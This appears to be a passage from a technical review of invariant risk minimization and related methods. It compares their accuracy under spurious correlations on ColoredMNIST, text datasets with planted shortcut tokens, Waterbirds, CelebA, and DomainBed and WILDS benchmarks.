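
In *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022) give a way to tell whether a failure comes from the objective or the optimization. They treat the ordinary loss and the invariance penalty as two goals. A predictor is Pareto optimal if no other predictor does better on one goal without doing worse on the other. If the invariant predictor is not Pareto optimal, the objective is at fault, because no penalty weight or optimizer would make that predictor the best choice. If it is Pareto optimal and training still misses it, the optimization is at fault. A fixed penalty weight can cause this, since minimizing a weighted sum cannot reach every Pareto optimal solution.

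When the digit disagrees with the label only 10% of the time, the two-bit model can have misleading rules with zero IRMv1 penalty and a lower loss than the invariant predictor. Chen and colleagues prove that adding the V-REx penalty eliminates these rules. They then compare the methods on the original ColoredMNIST and on a version with less label noise. Their optimizer, PAIR, adjusts the penalty weights during training.

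| Method | Test accuracy, digit wrong 25% of the time | Test accuracy, digit wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1% | 73.3% |
| IRMv1 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| V-REx | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Both penalties, fixed weights | 65.8% | 81.6% |
| Both penalties, PAIR | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Network without color | 72.2% | 86.5% |

On the original data, replacing IRMv1 with V-REx adds only 1.3 points, whereas pretraining added about 15 points to IRMv1 in the experiments of Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou. Most failures on the original data are therefore failures of optimization. With less label noise, IRMv1 beats ERM by 3.5 points and V-REx beats it by 9.6. The two-bit theory predicts a bad optimum for IRMv1 in this case, so the objective probably explains much of the difference between IRMv1 and V-REx.

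However, the theory does not fully explain these accuracies. In the two-bit model with the less noisy digit, even ERM is right 90% of the time. A real network cannot always identify the digit, and may then rely on the color. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reports that the predicted failure of IRMv1 was clearer in networks when color was the invariant feature and digit shape the shortcut. Color is easy to read from an image, so a network that should rely on color is closer to the two-bit model.

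### Model selection, batch size and width

Researchers who cannot look at the test data usually choose among trained networks by their accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. When Chen and colleagues selected ColoredMNIST networks this way, IRMv1 scored 9.9% in the reversed environment and ERM scored 10.0%. This method favors networks that use color, because they can score 85% on the held-out data, while networks that ignore color can score at most 75%. Including the invariance penalties in the selection criterion raised IRMv1's score to 24.2%, still far below the 67% it reaches with well-chosen settings.

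Batch size has a smaller effect. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) noticed in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* that most earlier work on ColoredMNIST computed each training step from the full 50,000 images. All seven IRM variants they tried improved by roughly 1 to 3 points with batches of 1,024.

They also replaced the single test environment with 19, in which the color was wrong in 5% to 95% of images. Averaged over these, IRMv1 with full batches scored 67.1% and ERM scored 49.2%. The gap between the best and worst environments was 3.4 points for IRMv1 and 91 points for ERM. IRM-Game, a variant that trains a separate last layer for each environment and averages them, did better than IRMv1 in the usual test environment but worse on average. A fixed network's accuracy changes linearly with the share of wrong colors, so these figures imply that IRM-Game had learned to use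 color in reverse instead of becoming invariant to it. This helps in the usual test environment, where the color is wrong in 90% of images.

When Zhang, Sharma and colleagues made the hidden layers wider than the standard 390 units, nearly all methods became less accurate. Malign overfitting would have this effect, since wider networks memorize more easily. But the drop could also occur because the standard training settings came from a search at 390 units and may suit wider networks less well.

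IRM can also remove planted shortcuts from larger networks. With a ResNet-18 and object images in which color was the shortcut, IRMv1 raised average accuracy from 41.1% to 64.4% and cut the difference between environments from 86 points to 4. On photographs paired with a misleading digit, it raised accuracy from 40.4% to 61.5%. IRMv1 made almost no difference on CelebA, where the task was to recognize smiling and the shortcut was hair color. ERM scored 72.4% and IRMv1 72.5%. The difference between environments was only 10.7 points with ERM, which left little to correct, but IRMv1 reduced it only to 10.2 points.

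### How much the environments must differ

Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, varied how much the rate of wrong colors differed between the two ColoredMNIST training environments, while keeping the average rate at 20%. IRMv1 beat ERM as soon as the environments differed at all, and did better than chance once the difference reached 5 percentage points. With larger differences, it approached the 70.6% accuracy of a network trained on grayscale images.

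The exact IRM constraint has the same effect for every nonzero difference, so something outside the threshold theorem must cause the poor results at small differences. Sampling noise is probably too small to explain them, since with 25,000 images per environment, label noise typically differs by only about 0.4 points by chance. The training settings are a more likely cause, because they came from a dataset with a difference of 10 points.

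Choe and colleagues also varied the digit's reliability between training environments, while color's reliability differed by 10 points. When the digit's reliability differed by 5 points, IRMv1 still reached 70.4% accuracy. When it differed by 10 points, accuracy fell to about 50%, and with larger differences the network relied increasingly on color. IRMv1 thus seems to favor whichever feature is more stable. An exact invariance constraint would rule out both features, because neither is invariant here.

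Guo, Zhang and colleagues found that IRM's performance on ColoredMNIST can drop sharply when the shortcut is very strongly correlated with the label (*Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*).

### Planted tokens in sentences

Choe and colleagues adapted ColoredMNIST to text. They ended most positive film-review sentences with a period and most negative ones with an exclamation mark. They used the same error rates as ColoredMNIST, including 25% label noise. When they reversed the punctuation, a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, scored 30.4% with ERM and 61.4% with IRMv1. The same model scored 61.5% when trained on unmodified data.

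In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, Dranker, He and Belinkov tested IRM on increasingly realistic data for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In a toy version with sentences of one or two letters, an extra letter indicated the correct label in 80% of examples in one training environment and 90% in the other. When the letter's relationship to the label was reversed at test time, ERM had 0% accuracy and IRM had 100%.

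They then used real sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset and trained all layers of BERT, a pretrained language model. To each pair they added one of three made-up tokens, each corresponding to a possible answer. The token matched the answer in 70% of examples in one environment and 90% in the other.

| Training | Token right 80% of the time | Token right 33% of the time | Token always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
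| ERM, no tokens in training | 90.0% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| ERM | 93.5% | 85.2% | 79.2% |
| IRM | 92.3% | 87.2% | 83.5% |

When the token was always wrong, IRM recovered 4.3 of the 9.8 points that ERM had lost to the shortcut. The gain was modest partly because ERM did not rely heavily on the token. BERT can answer about 90% of the questions from the sentences alone, while the token is right only 80% of the time on average. In ColoredMNIST, by contrast, label noise makes the shortcut the better predictor.

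For natural biases, such as negation words that suggest a contradiction, Dranker and colleagues had to construct the environments differently. They trained a model that saw only the biased feature, for example the second sentence without the first. They used its confident correct answers to find examples where the bias helps and its confident mistakes to find examples where it misleads. They then mixed these groups in different proportions to create environments with different strengths of bias.

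IRM beat ERM on such data, but its advantage was small and varied between random seeds. IRM tended to do better when the bias was strong and common and the training set was large. In other conditions, ERM often did better. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) point out that IRM helped less in that study when the environments were different genres of text than when they were constructed to differ in a known bias.

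### Three kinds of shortcut

Grunenwald and colleagues asked whether IRM's success depends on how a shortcut arises. They compared three mechanisms:

- **Label-generated feature.** The label determines a neutral word, such as "moon" or "sun", which they inserted before common words like "the" throughout the text. The inserted word matches the label in 70% of examples in one environment and 90% in the other, and 20% of the training labels are wrong.
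- **Confounding.** A hidden variable influences both the label and the inserted word. The word misrepresents that variable in 1% of examples in one environment and 10% in the other.
- **Selection bias.** Nothing is inserted. They selected examples so that an existing property, such as the length of the text or the star rating of a review, matches the label in 70% or 90% of cases.

The datasets were Amazon book reviews (helpful or not), AG News articles (four topics) and IMDB plot descriptions (thriller or romance). A frozen language model, DistilBERT, turned each text into 768 numbers, and ERM and IRM trained only a linear layer on top. The table gives accuracy with the shortcut reversed, first for ERM and then for IRM.

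| Shortcut | Amazon | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection bias | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM did better in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On data like the training data, it did worse by 2.2 to 11.7 points, as one would expect of a model that does not use a useful predictor.

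In sensitivity tests, IRM behaved like ERM when the environments were identical. It began to help when they differed slightly, and generally improved as the differences grew. As label noise increased, ERM relied increasingly on the shortcut, while IRM's accuracy on data where the shortcut was reversed changed much less.

The results for confounding are less secure than the others. Grunenwald and colleagues chose the penalty weight by comparing four values on their accuracy with reversed shortcuts, which already favors IRM. They write that every IRM setting beat ERM in this search, but their figures for confounding show ERM beating the best of the four by about 1 to 3 points at every noise level on all three datasets. The search averaged over different shortcut strengths, which may partly explain the conflict with the main results. ERM also did better on AG News with label-generated words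 and no label noise, scoring 80.7% against 73.3% for IRM at the penalty they finally chose.

### Gender and actor names

Two other datasets in the same study have shortcuts that are less artificial. In Bias in Bios, the task was to tell two professions apart, such as physician and nurse, from short biographies. Gender matched the profession's majority in 99% of examples in one training environment, 80% in the other, and in none of the test examples. Over ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%. The gain was larger for professions with similar biographies (44 points) than for very different ones (27 points), mainly because ERM relied on gender more when the professions were hard to distinguish. For attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, IRM reached only 47.1%.

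The other dataset, ActorCorr, contains film reviews with actors' names swapped in. Morgan Freeman usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. With a penalty weight of 10, IRM reduced the average harm caused by a misleading name from 18.6 to 14.6 points, and overall accuracy rose from 73.9% to 74.5%. A weight of 100 reduced the harm to 4.9 points but lowered overall accuracy to 70.4%.

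The figure of 4.9 points is misleadingly low because it averages two effects that partly cancel. At that weight, putting Freeman into negative reviews lowered accuracy by 14.8 points, while putting Sandler into positive reviews raised it by 5.1. Both names now pushed predictions toward "positive". Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that DistilBERT's existing associations with the two actors may be responsible. Errors that cancel in the IRMv1 penalty may also contribute.

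The frozen encoder makes all these results easier to interpret but limits what they can show about deep networks. In the experiments with planted words, the linear layer has 768 weights per class and tens of thousands of training texts, so it cannot memorize the texts, and it cannot change the features. The study therefore shows that IRM can work for a linear predictor on realistic, non-Gaussian features. Dranker and colleagues trained all of BERT and found smaller gains, but their data had no added label noise, so training the encoder may not explain the difference.

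### How many dimensions does a planted shortcut have?

None of the experiments with planted shortcuts measured the shortcut's dimension, so it has to be inferred before the results can be compared with Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold for the number of environments. If a choice between two colors or two words counts as one dimension, two environments are enough, and the successes on ColoredMNIST and the two-class text tasks agree with the theory.

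The four-topic news task is harder to classify. It takes three numbers to encode which of four words a text contains, so a simple count would require four environments. IRM succeeded with two, probably because all four words become more or less reliable together. Suppose the inserted word matches the topic with probability $p_e$ and is otherwise equally likely to be any of the other three. If a featurizer reports only that the word belongs to some group of $s$ words, the chance that the topic is one of the $s$ matching topics is

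$$p_e + \frac{(s-1)(1-p_e)}{3}.$$

For $p_e = 0.7$ and $0.9$, this gives 0.70 and 0.90 for a single word, 0.80 and 0.93 for two words, and 0.90 and 0.97 for three. Every grouping's relation to the topic differs between the two environments, so full IRM rejects them all. IRMv1 also penalizes every rule that uses only the inserted word, although a rule that combines that word with the rest of the text might avoid the penalty.

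In the two-dimensional Gaussian example, by contrast, the shortcut survived because one feature became stronger as the other became weaker, and their sum stayed the same. Whether planted shortcuts survive therefore depends on whether some combination of them stays stable across environments, so counting dimensions can overstate the number of environments needed. The same reasoning applies to the three tokens in the BERT experiment and to the biographies. In the biographies, gender shows in names, pronouns and other words, so it probably affects many of DistilBERT's 768 outputs, but its link to the profession changes in all of them at once.

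*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tested IRM on digits with two colors for each label. The two colors of a label appeared in a ratio of 60:40 in one environment and 40:60 in the other, and IRM did no better than ERM. If the labels shared no colors, the rule "either of these two colors" predicted the label perfectly in both environments and so satisfied IRM's invariance condition. Splitting the data into four environments, each with one fixed color per label, did not help either, because the same rule still held in all of them.

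A sharper test of the threshold would plant two independent words in each text. In one environment, the first word would match the label 90% of the time and the second 70%, and in the other environment these rates would be swapped. When the words agree, they are right 95.5% of the time in either environment, so a rule that counts them equally looks invariant. In a third environment where each word is right 90% of the time, that accuracy would rise to 98.8%, and the rule would no longer look invariant. If the threshold carries over to networks, IRM should rely on the words with two environments and stop relying on them with three, even if the total number of texts stays the same.

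## Experiments that separate a network's features from its last layer

The linear-Gaussian theorems could describe a deep network's last layer, even though the rest of the network is far from linear, if the features that reach that layer are roughly a linear function of the hidden features in the data. Several experiments test this by freezing a trained network's features and fitting only a new last layer.

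### How a network could reduce to the linear model

In the linear-Gaussian model, the input is a linear mixture of the invariant features $z_c$ and the environmental features $z_e$. The pixels of a photograph do not mix animals and backgrounds in this way. But suppose that training has undone most of the nonlinearity, so that the network's final features are

$$h(x) \approx M\begin{pmatrix} z_c \\ z_e \end{pmatrix},$$

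where $M$ is a matrix that loses none of the hidden features. Any linear rule on $h(x)$ is then a linear rule on $z_c$ and $z_e$, and vice versa. The environment threshold applies with $h(x)$ in place of the input, and $d_e$ becomes the number of environmental dimensions in the network's features.

The argument fails if the network has not learned the invariant features, or if $M$ changes between environments. It also covers only an objective's effect on the last layer. Training a whole network with IRM can change the features too, so the argument is most useful if invariance objectives mainly affect the last layer.

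### Using test-domain data for the last layer only

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), who had proved the threshold theorem two years earlier, argued for this view in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*. They used image datasets in which each environment, or domain, is a style or source of images. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with ERM on all domains except one and froze its features. They then fitted a new last layer to images from every domain, including the one left out. They call this "cheating", since a real learner would have no data from the test domain. They measured accuracy on other images from that domain.

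The new last layer was about 10 to 15 points more accurate than the best methods that did not use test-domain data. Rosenfeld and colleagues also trained the whole network on all domains. This rarely did much better than changing only the last layer, though the gap was about 5 points on a few domains. The features that ERM had learned without the test domain therefore contained most of the information needed to classify images from that domain.

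A network with thousands of features might allow this for almost any task, whatever it had learned. One check was to fit a last layer in the same way to a network that had only been pretrained. This did not do well, so fine-tuning on the training domains was necessary. Reducing the number of features preserved the overall pattern, but the advantage over ordinary ERM shrank when few features were left.

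The experiment suggests that the main problem is in the last layer, but it does not show that the training environments contain enough information to fix it. In the earlier two-dimensional Gaussian example, the rule that ERM and IRM learn is wrong on 71.8% of examples when the test mean is $(-2,0)$. If we add the test environment to the two training environments and fit the best single linear rule to all three, the test error drops to between 17% and 18%, close to the 15.9% error from using the invariant feature alone. The features are perfect in both cases, but the two original environments do not identify the better rule.

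The linear-Gaussian account of failure therefore predicts a large gain from test-domain data, but other problems could produce the same gain. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, distinguish correlation shift, in which the relation between input and label changes, from diversity shift, in which the inputs look different. In their theory, averaging the weights of several networks helps only against diversity shift. Averaging improved accuracy on the real image datasets of DomainBed, a standard benchmark, but failed on ColoredMNIST. Rosenfeld and colleagues used datasets from the same benchmark, so adapting the last layer to an unfamiliar style, rather than correcting a reversed shortcut, may explain much of their gain.

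### Invariance objectives on frozen features

Rosenfeld and colleagues then compared objectives for fitting the last layer without test-domain data. IRM needs a featurizer as well as a last layer, so they added a linear layer on top of the frozen features to serve as the featurizer. This setup matches the setting of the threshold theorem, with the network's features as the input.

Their own method, domain-adjusted regression (DARE), does not look for invariant features. It assumes that each domain distorts a shared set of hidden features in its own way, and it tries to undo the distortion. Let $\mu_e$ and $\Sigma_e$ be the mean and covariance of the frozen features $h$ in domain $e$. With $k$ classes, DARE solves

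$$\min_\beta \sum_e \mathbb{E}_e\!\left[\ell\big(\beta^\top \Sigma_e^{-1/2} h,\, y\big)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{softmax}\big(\beta^\top \Sigma_e^{-1/2}\mu_e\big) = \tfrac{1}{k}\mathbf{1} \ \text{ for every } e.$$

Multiplying the features by $\Sigma_e^{-1/2}$ gives them the same covariance in every domain. The constraint makes the classifier assign equal probability to every class for each domain's average image, so a shift in the domain's mean should not affect the prediction. For a new domain, DARE averages the adjustments from the training domains.

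The table gives test accuracy in percent. The ranges for Art, one of the four domains of Office-Home, are 90% confidence intervals. The other columns are averages over all the domains of a dataset.

| Last-layer objective | Office-Home, Art | Office-Home | PACS | VLCS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 61.4 ± 1.9 | 66.0 | 83.9 | 77.9 | 40.1 |
| IRM | 62.1 ± 1.5 | 67.0 | 84.1 | 77.6 | 42.0 |
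| GroupDRO | 62.5 ± 0.5 | 67.3 | 84.1 | 78.1 | 40.2 |
| ERM, reweighted by domain size | 62.5 ± 0.8 | 67.0 | 84.0 | 78.1 | 41.9 |
| DARE | 64.7 ± 0.8 | 69.2 | 84.9 | 77.7 | 42.4 |

The intervals come from three runs and a formula based on the normal distribution. The t-distribution, which suits such small samples better, would make them about 1.8 times as wide. However, all methods used the same features in each run, so paired comparisons are more sensitive than comparing the intervals. DARE was the best method on all four Office-Home domains by a paired test at the 10% level.

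IRM beat plain ERM by about 1 point on Office-Home and 2 on DomainNet. But it was within half a point of reweighted ERM on all four datasets, and its accuracy fell as its penalty grew. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM's advantage over plain ERM came mainly from how it weights the domains.

This fits the prediction that IRM gains little below the environment threshold. Three of the datasets have three training domains each, and DomainNet has five. The condition $E > d_e$ would hold only if the frozen features had at most two environmental dimensions, or four for DomainNet. That seems too few to describe the difference between a painting and a product photograph. (The theorem covers two classes, and the requirement may be weaker with more, as it is for ISR-Multiclass.)

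The cause is less clear, but it may be sampling noise. Many domains had fewer images than the network had features, so even the best weights on invariant features would differ between domains by chance, and a strong penalty would suppress those features too. Optimization may also have contributed, since IRM often diverged until Rosenfeld and colleagues lowered the learning rate. A vanished penalty is a less likely cause. The last layer was fitted to the same images as the network, so it could have classified nearly all of them correctly and made IRM's penalty vanish, but then increasing the penalty's weight would not have lowered accuracy. IRM can work as a last-layer objective, since it clearly beat ERM in the study of planted words, which used a frozen text encoder.

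Rosenfeld and colleagues also fitted a separate last layer to each domain and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting weights. A similarity of 1 would mean that the weights point in the same direction in every domain. The average was between 0.59 and 0.69 on Office-Home and between 0.20 and 0.44 on VLCS, depending on the test domain. These features are far from satisfying IRM's constraint, although noise probably lowers the similarities. DARE's adjustment raised the similarity on VLCS to between 0.59 and 0.72, but DARE was no more accurate than ERM there. On Office-Home, the similarity rose by only about 0.06 on average, and accuracy rose by 3 points. Better agreement between the domains' last layers is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy in a new domain.

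DARE's theory also replaces the sharp threshold on the number of environments with a more gradual one. For regression, DARE finds the best worst-case rule once it has as many environments as directions in which the domain means vary. With fewer, its extra error has an upper bound that shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{E}$, where $E$ is the number of environments, if a few directions account for most of the variation. So having too few environments need not cause complete failure, even when the last layer is linear.

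### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, ran a similar test on data with known shortcuts. They trained a network with ERM, discarded its last layer and fitted a logistic regression to its features on held-out data. The held-out data had the same number of examples in each group (each combination of label and shortcut), so the shortcut no longer predicted the label. The table gives accuracy on the worst group. GroupDRO trained the whole network using the training data's group labels.

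| Dataset | ERM | ERM with a new last layer | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Even networks that seemed to rely entirely on a shortcut had often learned the invariant feature. In a five-class version of ColoredMNIST, the color matched the label in 99.5% of training images. A network trained with ERM misclassified every example in its worst group, but a new last layer raised that group's accuracy to 80.4%. A network trained without the correlation reached 94.5%.

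They also found direct support for a linear account on Waterbirds. They gave a trained network the bird alone, the background alone and the full image. The pre-softmax outputs for the bird and the background added up to approximately the output for the full image, much as contributions to the log-odds add up in the linear-Gaussian model. But additivity may be more likely in composite images like these than in natural photographs.

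*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compares the features learned by ERM with those learned by methods designed to resist shortcuts. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for GroupDRO. Retraining each network's last layer on balanced data changed these to 91.1% and 90.0%. Across all six image and text datasets, the robust methods kept an advantage of at most 1 or 2 points over ERM after retraining. GroupDRO thus mainly improved the last layer. Weight decay had a similar effect on CelebA, where networks trained without it had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest afterwards.

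Neither study tested IRM. If it worked in the same way, a theory of the last layer would cover most of what IRM does to a deep network. But in the FeAT experiments on ColoredMNIST, IRMv1 did better when it could change ERM's features than when they were frozen, so some of its effect there may come from changing the features.

Retraining the last layer also showed that a network's features differ between its training data and new data. When Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new last layer for a CelebA network to a balanced subset of the network's own training data, worst-group accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 88.3% when they fitted it to held-out data. When they removed the minority group, blond men, from the network's training data and used those images only to fit the last layer, worst-group accuracy rose to 89.0%.

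A network's features for minority examples it has trained on differ from its features for new examples of the same kind. The reduction to the linear model assumes that the features $h(x)$ behave the same way on both. This difference is a reason to fit last layers on held-out data from the training environments, which the comparison of IRM and DARE did not do.

### Subspace recovery in trained networks

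Balanced data and test-domain data contain information that an invariance method normally lacks. Wang and colleagues derived two methods, ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov, from the Gaussian classification model. Both find and remove environmental directions using only training data with environment labels. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* applied them to features from trained networks, treating each value of the shortcut as an environment. On Waterbirds, for example, images with water backgrounds formed one environment and images with land backgrounds formed the other. The table gives worst-group accuracy for networks trained with ERM, averaged over ten runs.

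| Dataset | Original last layer | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| CelebA | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 72.6% | 74.2% |

ISR-Cov did better than ISR-Mean on all three datasets. One would expect this if the shortcut occupies several dimensions of the network's features, because ISR-Mean can remove only one dimension when it has two environments. ISR-Mean did better on features from CLIP, a vision model pretrained on captioned images. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy with CLIP's features was 53.0% for an ordinary last layer, 71.8% for ISR-Mean and 55.8% for ISR-Cov. On features from networks trained with GroupDRO, both methods changed worst-group accuracy little, except for gains of 2 to 3 points on CelebA.

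These results are the best evidence that a method from the linear-Gaussian theory can improve a deep network using only its training environments. They do not show that the features follow the Gaussian model, which Waterbirds contradicts in at least two ways. In the model, each label makes up the same share of every environment, but waterbirds make up 85% of the training images with water and under 2% of those with land. The model's environmental features also change sign with the label, but when the background defines the environment, both kinds of bird in an environment have the same background. ISR-Mean can still find the background direction because it compares images of a single class across environments.

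The environment labels also reveal the shortcut, which makes the task easier than usual. However, ISR-Mean still reached 73.4% when only 10% of the Waterbirds images had these labels.

For comparison, Kirichenko and colleagues reached 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA by retraining on balanced held-out data. The starting networks differed, so the gaps of about 10 points only roughly indicate what could not be identified from the training environments. On MultiNLI, ISR-Cov came within a point of balanced retraining.

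### When the features are missing

A new last layer cannot recover information that the network has discarded. Kirichenko and colleagues found this limit using images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder-to-classify object in the bottom half. The label depends on the bottom half, and the digit is the shortcut. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer could classify the bottom half almost as well as a network trained without the shortcut. It could not do so when the digit always matched the label and the bottom half showed a car or a truck.

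They also tested how well a new last layer works on features learned for another task. After last-layer retraining, a network trained only to tell 0 from 1 reached 92.5% accuracy on the digits 7 and 9 and 92.1% on coats and dresses, but only 61.4% on cars and trucks. High accuracy after retraining therefore does not prove that a network learned the invariant feature during its original training. In the tests with a 95% or 99% match, the original networks did better than this control on every dataset.

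Pretraining raises the same difficulty. A network pretrained on ImageNet reached 88.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with only a new last layer. Izmailov and colleagues reached 94.0% with a larger pretrained network, and fine-tuning it on Waterbirds raised this only to 94.3%. They advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning. CelebA is more informative, since a network trained on it from random weights reached 85.0%, compared with 73.1% for the ImageNet features. On Waterbirds, which is much smaller, a network trained from scratch reached only 53.9%. Networks can thus learn an invariant feature from biased data without pretraining, at least when the dataset is large.

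A network's earlier layers may contain useful information that is lost by the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) selects features from all layers, retrains a classifier on them, and reports significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. In terms of the linear theory, a failure could therefore occur because the invariant features $z_c$ are partly missing from $h(x)$, and adding environments would not fix this unless it also changed $h(x)$.

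### Are frozen features Gaussian?

No one appears to have published measurements of whether frozen features are close to Gaussian given the label and environment. Individual features of a ResNet-50 cannot be exactly Gaussian, because each one is an average of ReLU outputs, which are never negative. Weighted sums of many such features could still be close to Gaussian.

The exact shape of the feature distribution may not matter much, because with squared error the best linear last layer depends only on means and covariances. With classification losses, the best layer depends on more than these. Rosenfeld and colleagues need Gaussian features to derive their formula for DARE's classifier, but in simulations the formula held approximately for other symmetric distributions with independent dimensions.

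Knowing $d_e$, the number of environmental dimensions in the frozen features, would be more useful. One could estimate it by computing the average features of one class in each environment and counting the independent directions in which these averages differ. But with $E$ environments, the averages can differ in at most $E-1$ independent directions. Three training domains can therefore reveal at most two environmental dimensions, even if the features have hundreds. Measuring $d_e$ this way requires a dataset with many more environments than environmental dimensions, and enough held-out examples in each environment to distinguish real differences from sampling noise.

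## Benchmarks with natural distribution shifts and large pretrained models

IRM can beat ERM when an experimenter adds a spurious correlation to the training data and reverses it at test time, but it rarely does so on benchmarks made from existing photographs, medical images or survey records. The linear-Gaussian theorems predict this, because most benchmarks have only a few environments, but so do several other explanations.

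### DomainBed and WILDS

Early papers on invariance objectives used different networks, datasets and tuning methods, so their results were hard to compare. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced DomainBed, which compares 14 algorithms under the same conditions on seven image datasets. Two of the datasets, ColoredMNIST and a set of rotated digits, are artificial. In the other five, the environments are styles or sources of images, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in PACS, or camera-trap locations in Terra Incognita. In each run, the network trained on all environments except one and was tested on that one. For the five natural datasets, the network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

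Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and test environment. For IRM, those 20 settings also had to cover the strength of the penalty and the step at which it starts. They chose among the 20 networks in three ways: by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments, by leaving out each training environment in turn and measuring accuracy on it, and by accuracy on images from the test environment. They call the last method an oracle, since a real user would have no such images. They repeated the whole study three times and trained 58,000 networks.

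The table gives test accuracy in percent for ordinary selection, which uses held-out images from the training environments, and for the oracle.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | V-REx | ERM, oracle | IRM, oracle | V-REx, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 51.5 | 52.0 | 51.8 | 57.8 | 67.7 | 67.0 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.9 | 97.8 | 97.5 | 97.9 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 77.6 | 76.9 | 78.1 |
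| PACS | 85.5 | 83.5 | 84.9 | 86.7 | 84.5 | 87.2 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 | 64.3 | 66.4 | 66.4 | 63.0 | 65.7 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 47.6 | 46.4 | 53.0 | 50.5 | 51.4 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 33.9 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 28.0 | 30.1 |
| Average | 66.6 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 68.7 | 66.9 | 68.2 |

The ColoredMNIST scores average over all three choices of test environment, so they are not comparable with earlier figures for the reversed environment alone. A method that scored about 10% in the reversed environment and 72% in each of the others would average 51.5%.

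With ordinary model selection, IRM and V-REx average about one point below ERM, and nearly all of the gap comes from DomainNet. Over the other six datasets, the three averages are within half a point of each other. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz instead selected models by leaving out each training environment in turn, the averages were 63.2% for ERM, 62.0% for IRM and 60.6% for V-REx. They conclude that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point, although in their own results CORAL beat it by 1.8 points with leave-one-out selection.

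This design makes a tie with ERM more likely, because most of the algorithms behave like ERM under some settings, such as a penalty weight near zero, and ordinary model selection can choose those settings. The tie therefore does not show what an active penalty would do.

In 2021, Koh and colleagues introduced another benchmark, WILDS, with ten datasets of real-world shifts, including satellite images and tissue slides. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits it with showing that large performance gaps remain under natural shifts, even for methods that excel on synthetic tasks. In the FeAT experiments, IRM still had a much higher worst-group accuracy than ERM on one WILDS dataset, CivilComments. But the groups in that test also appear in the training data, so the task is closer to Waterbirds than to generalizing to a new hospital.

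Newer comparisons have not overturned the DomainBed result. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, tested methods on the five natural datasets with a much stronger starting network, a version of CLIP. ERM averaged 65.5% and CORAL, the only method they tested that matches features across environments, averaged 65.0%. Other methods reached up to 78.1%, mostly by averaging weights or by keeping the network close to its pretrained state.

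### Five explanations and their predictions

At least five explanations could account for the ties between invariance objectives and ERM.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| There are too few environments for the shortcut's dimensions. | IRM gains a lead as environments become more varied, even with the same amount of data. Its penalty is close to zero on held-out data from the training environments. |
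| The network fits every training example. | The penalty is close to zero on the training data only. Smaller networks or early stopping help. |
| Optimization or model selection is poor. | IRM gains a lead with better training settings or a better selection rule. |
| Shortcuts do not reverse in the test data. | Even a perfect invariant predictor ties with ERM or loses to it. |
| Features that do not cause the label are still useful in new environments. | A model that uses only causes of the label does worse than one that uses everything. |

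The DomainBed scores are most informative about model selection. On ColoredMNIST, oracle selection raises IRM's score by almost 16 points and puts it 10 points ahead of ERM, which is consistent with IRM's sensitivity to tuning in earlier experiments. On the five natural datasets, IRM is behind ERM even with oracle selection, and V-REx is ahead of ERM by at most half a point. A better way to choose among the 20 networks would therefore not have produced a clear lead there.

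Poor optimization could still explain IRM's low accuracy on DomainNet. IRM scored 33.9% with ordinary model selection but only 28.0% with oracle selection, even though oracle selection uses images from the test environment. Oracle selection was limited to the final state of each network, while ordinary selection could use an earlier one. A penalty that damages the network late in training would produce this pattern, but the standard errors of 2.8 and 5.1 points are too large to be sure.

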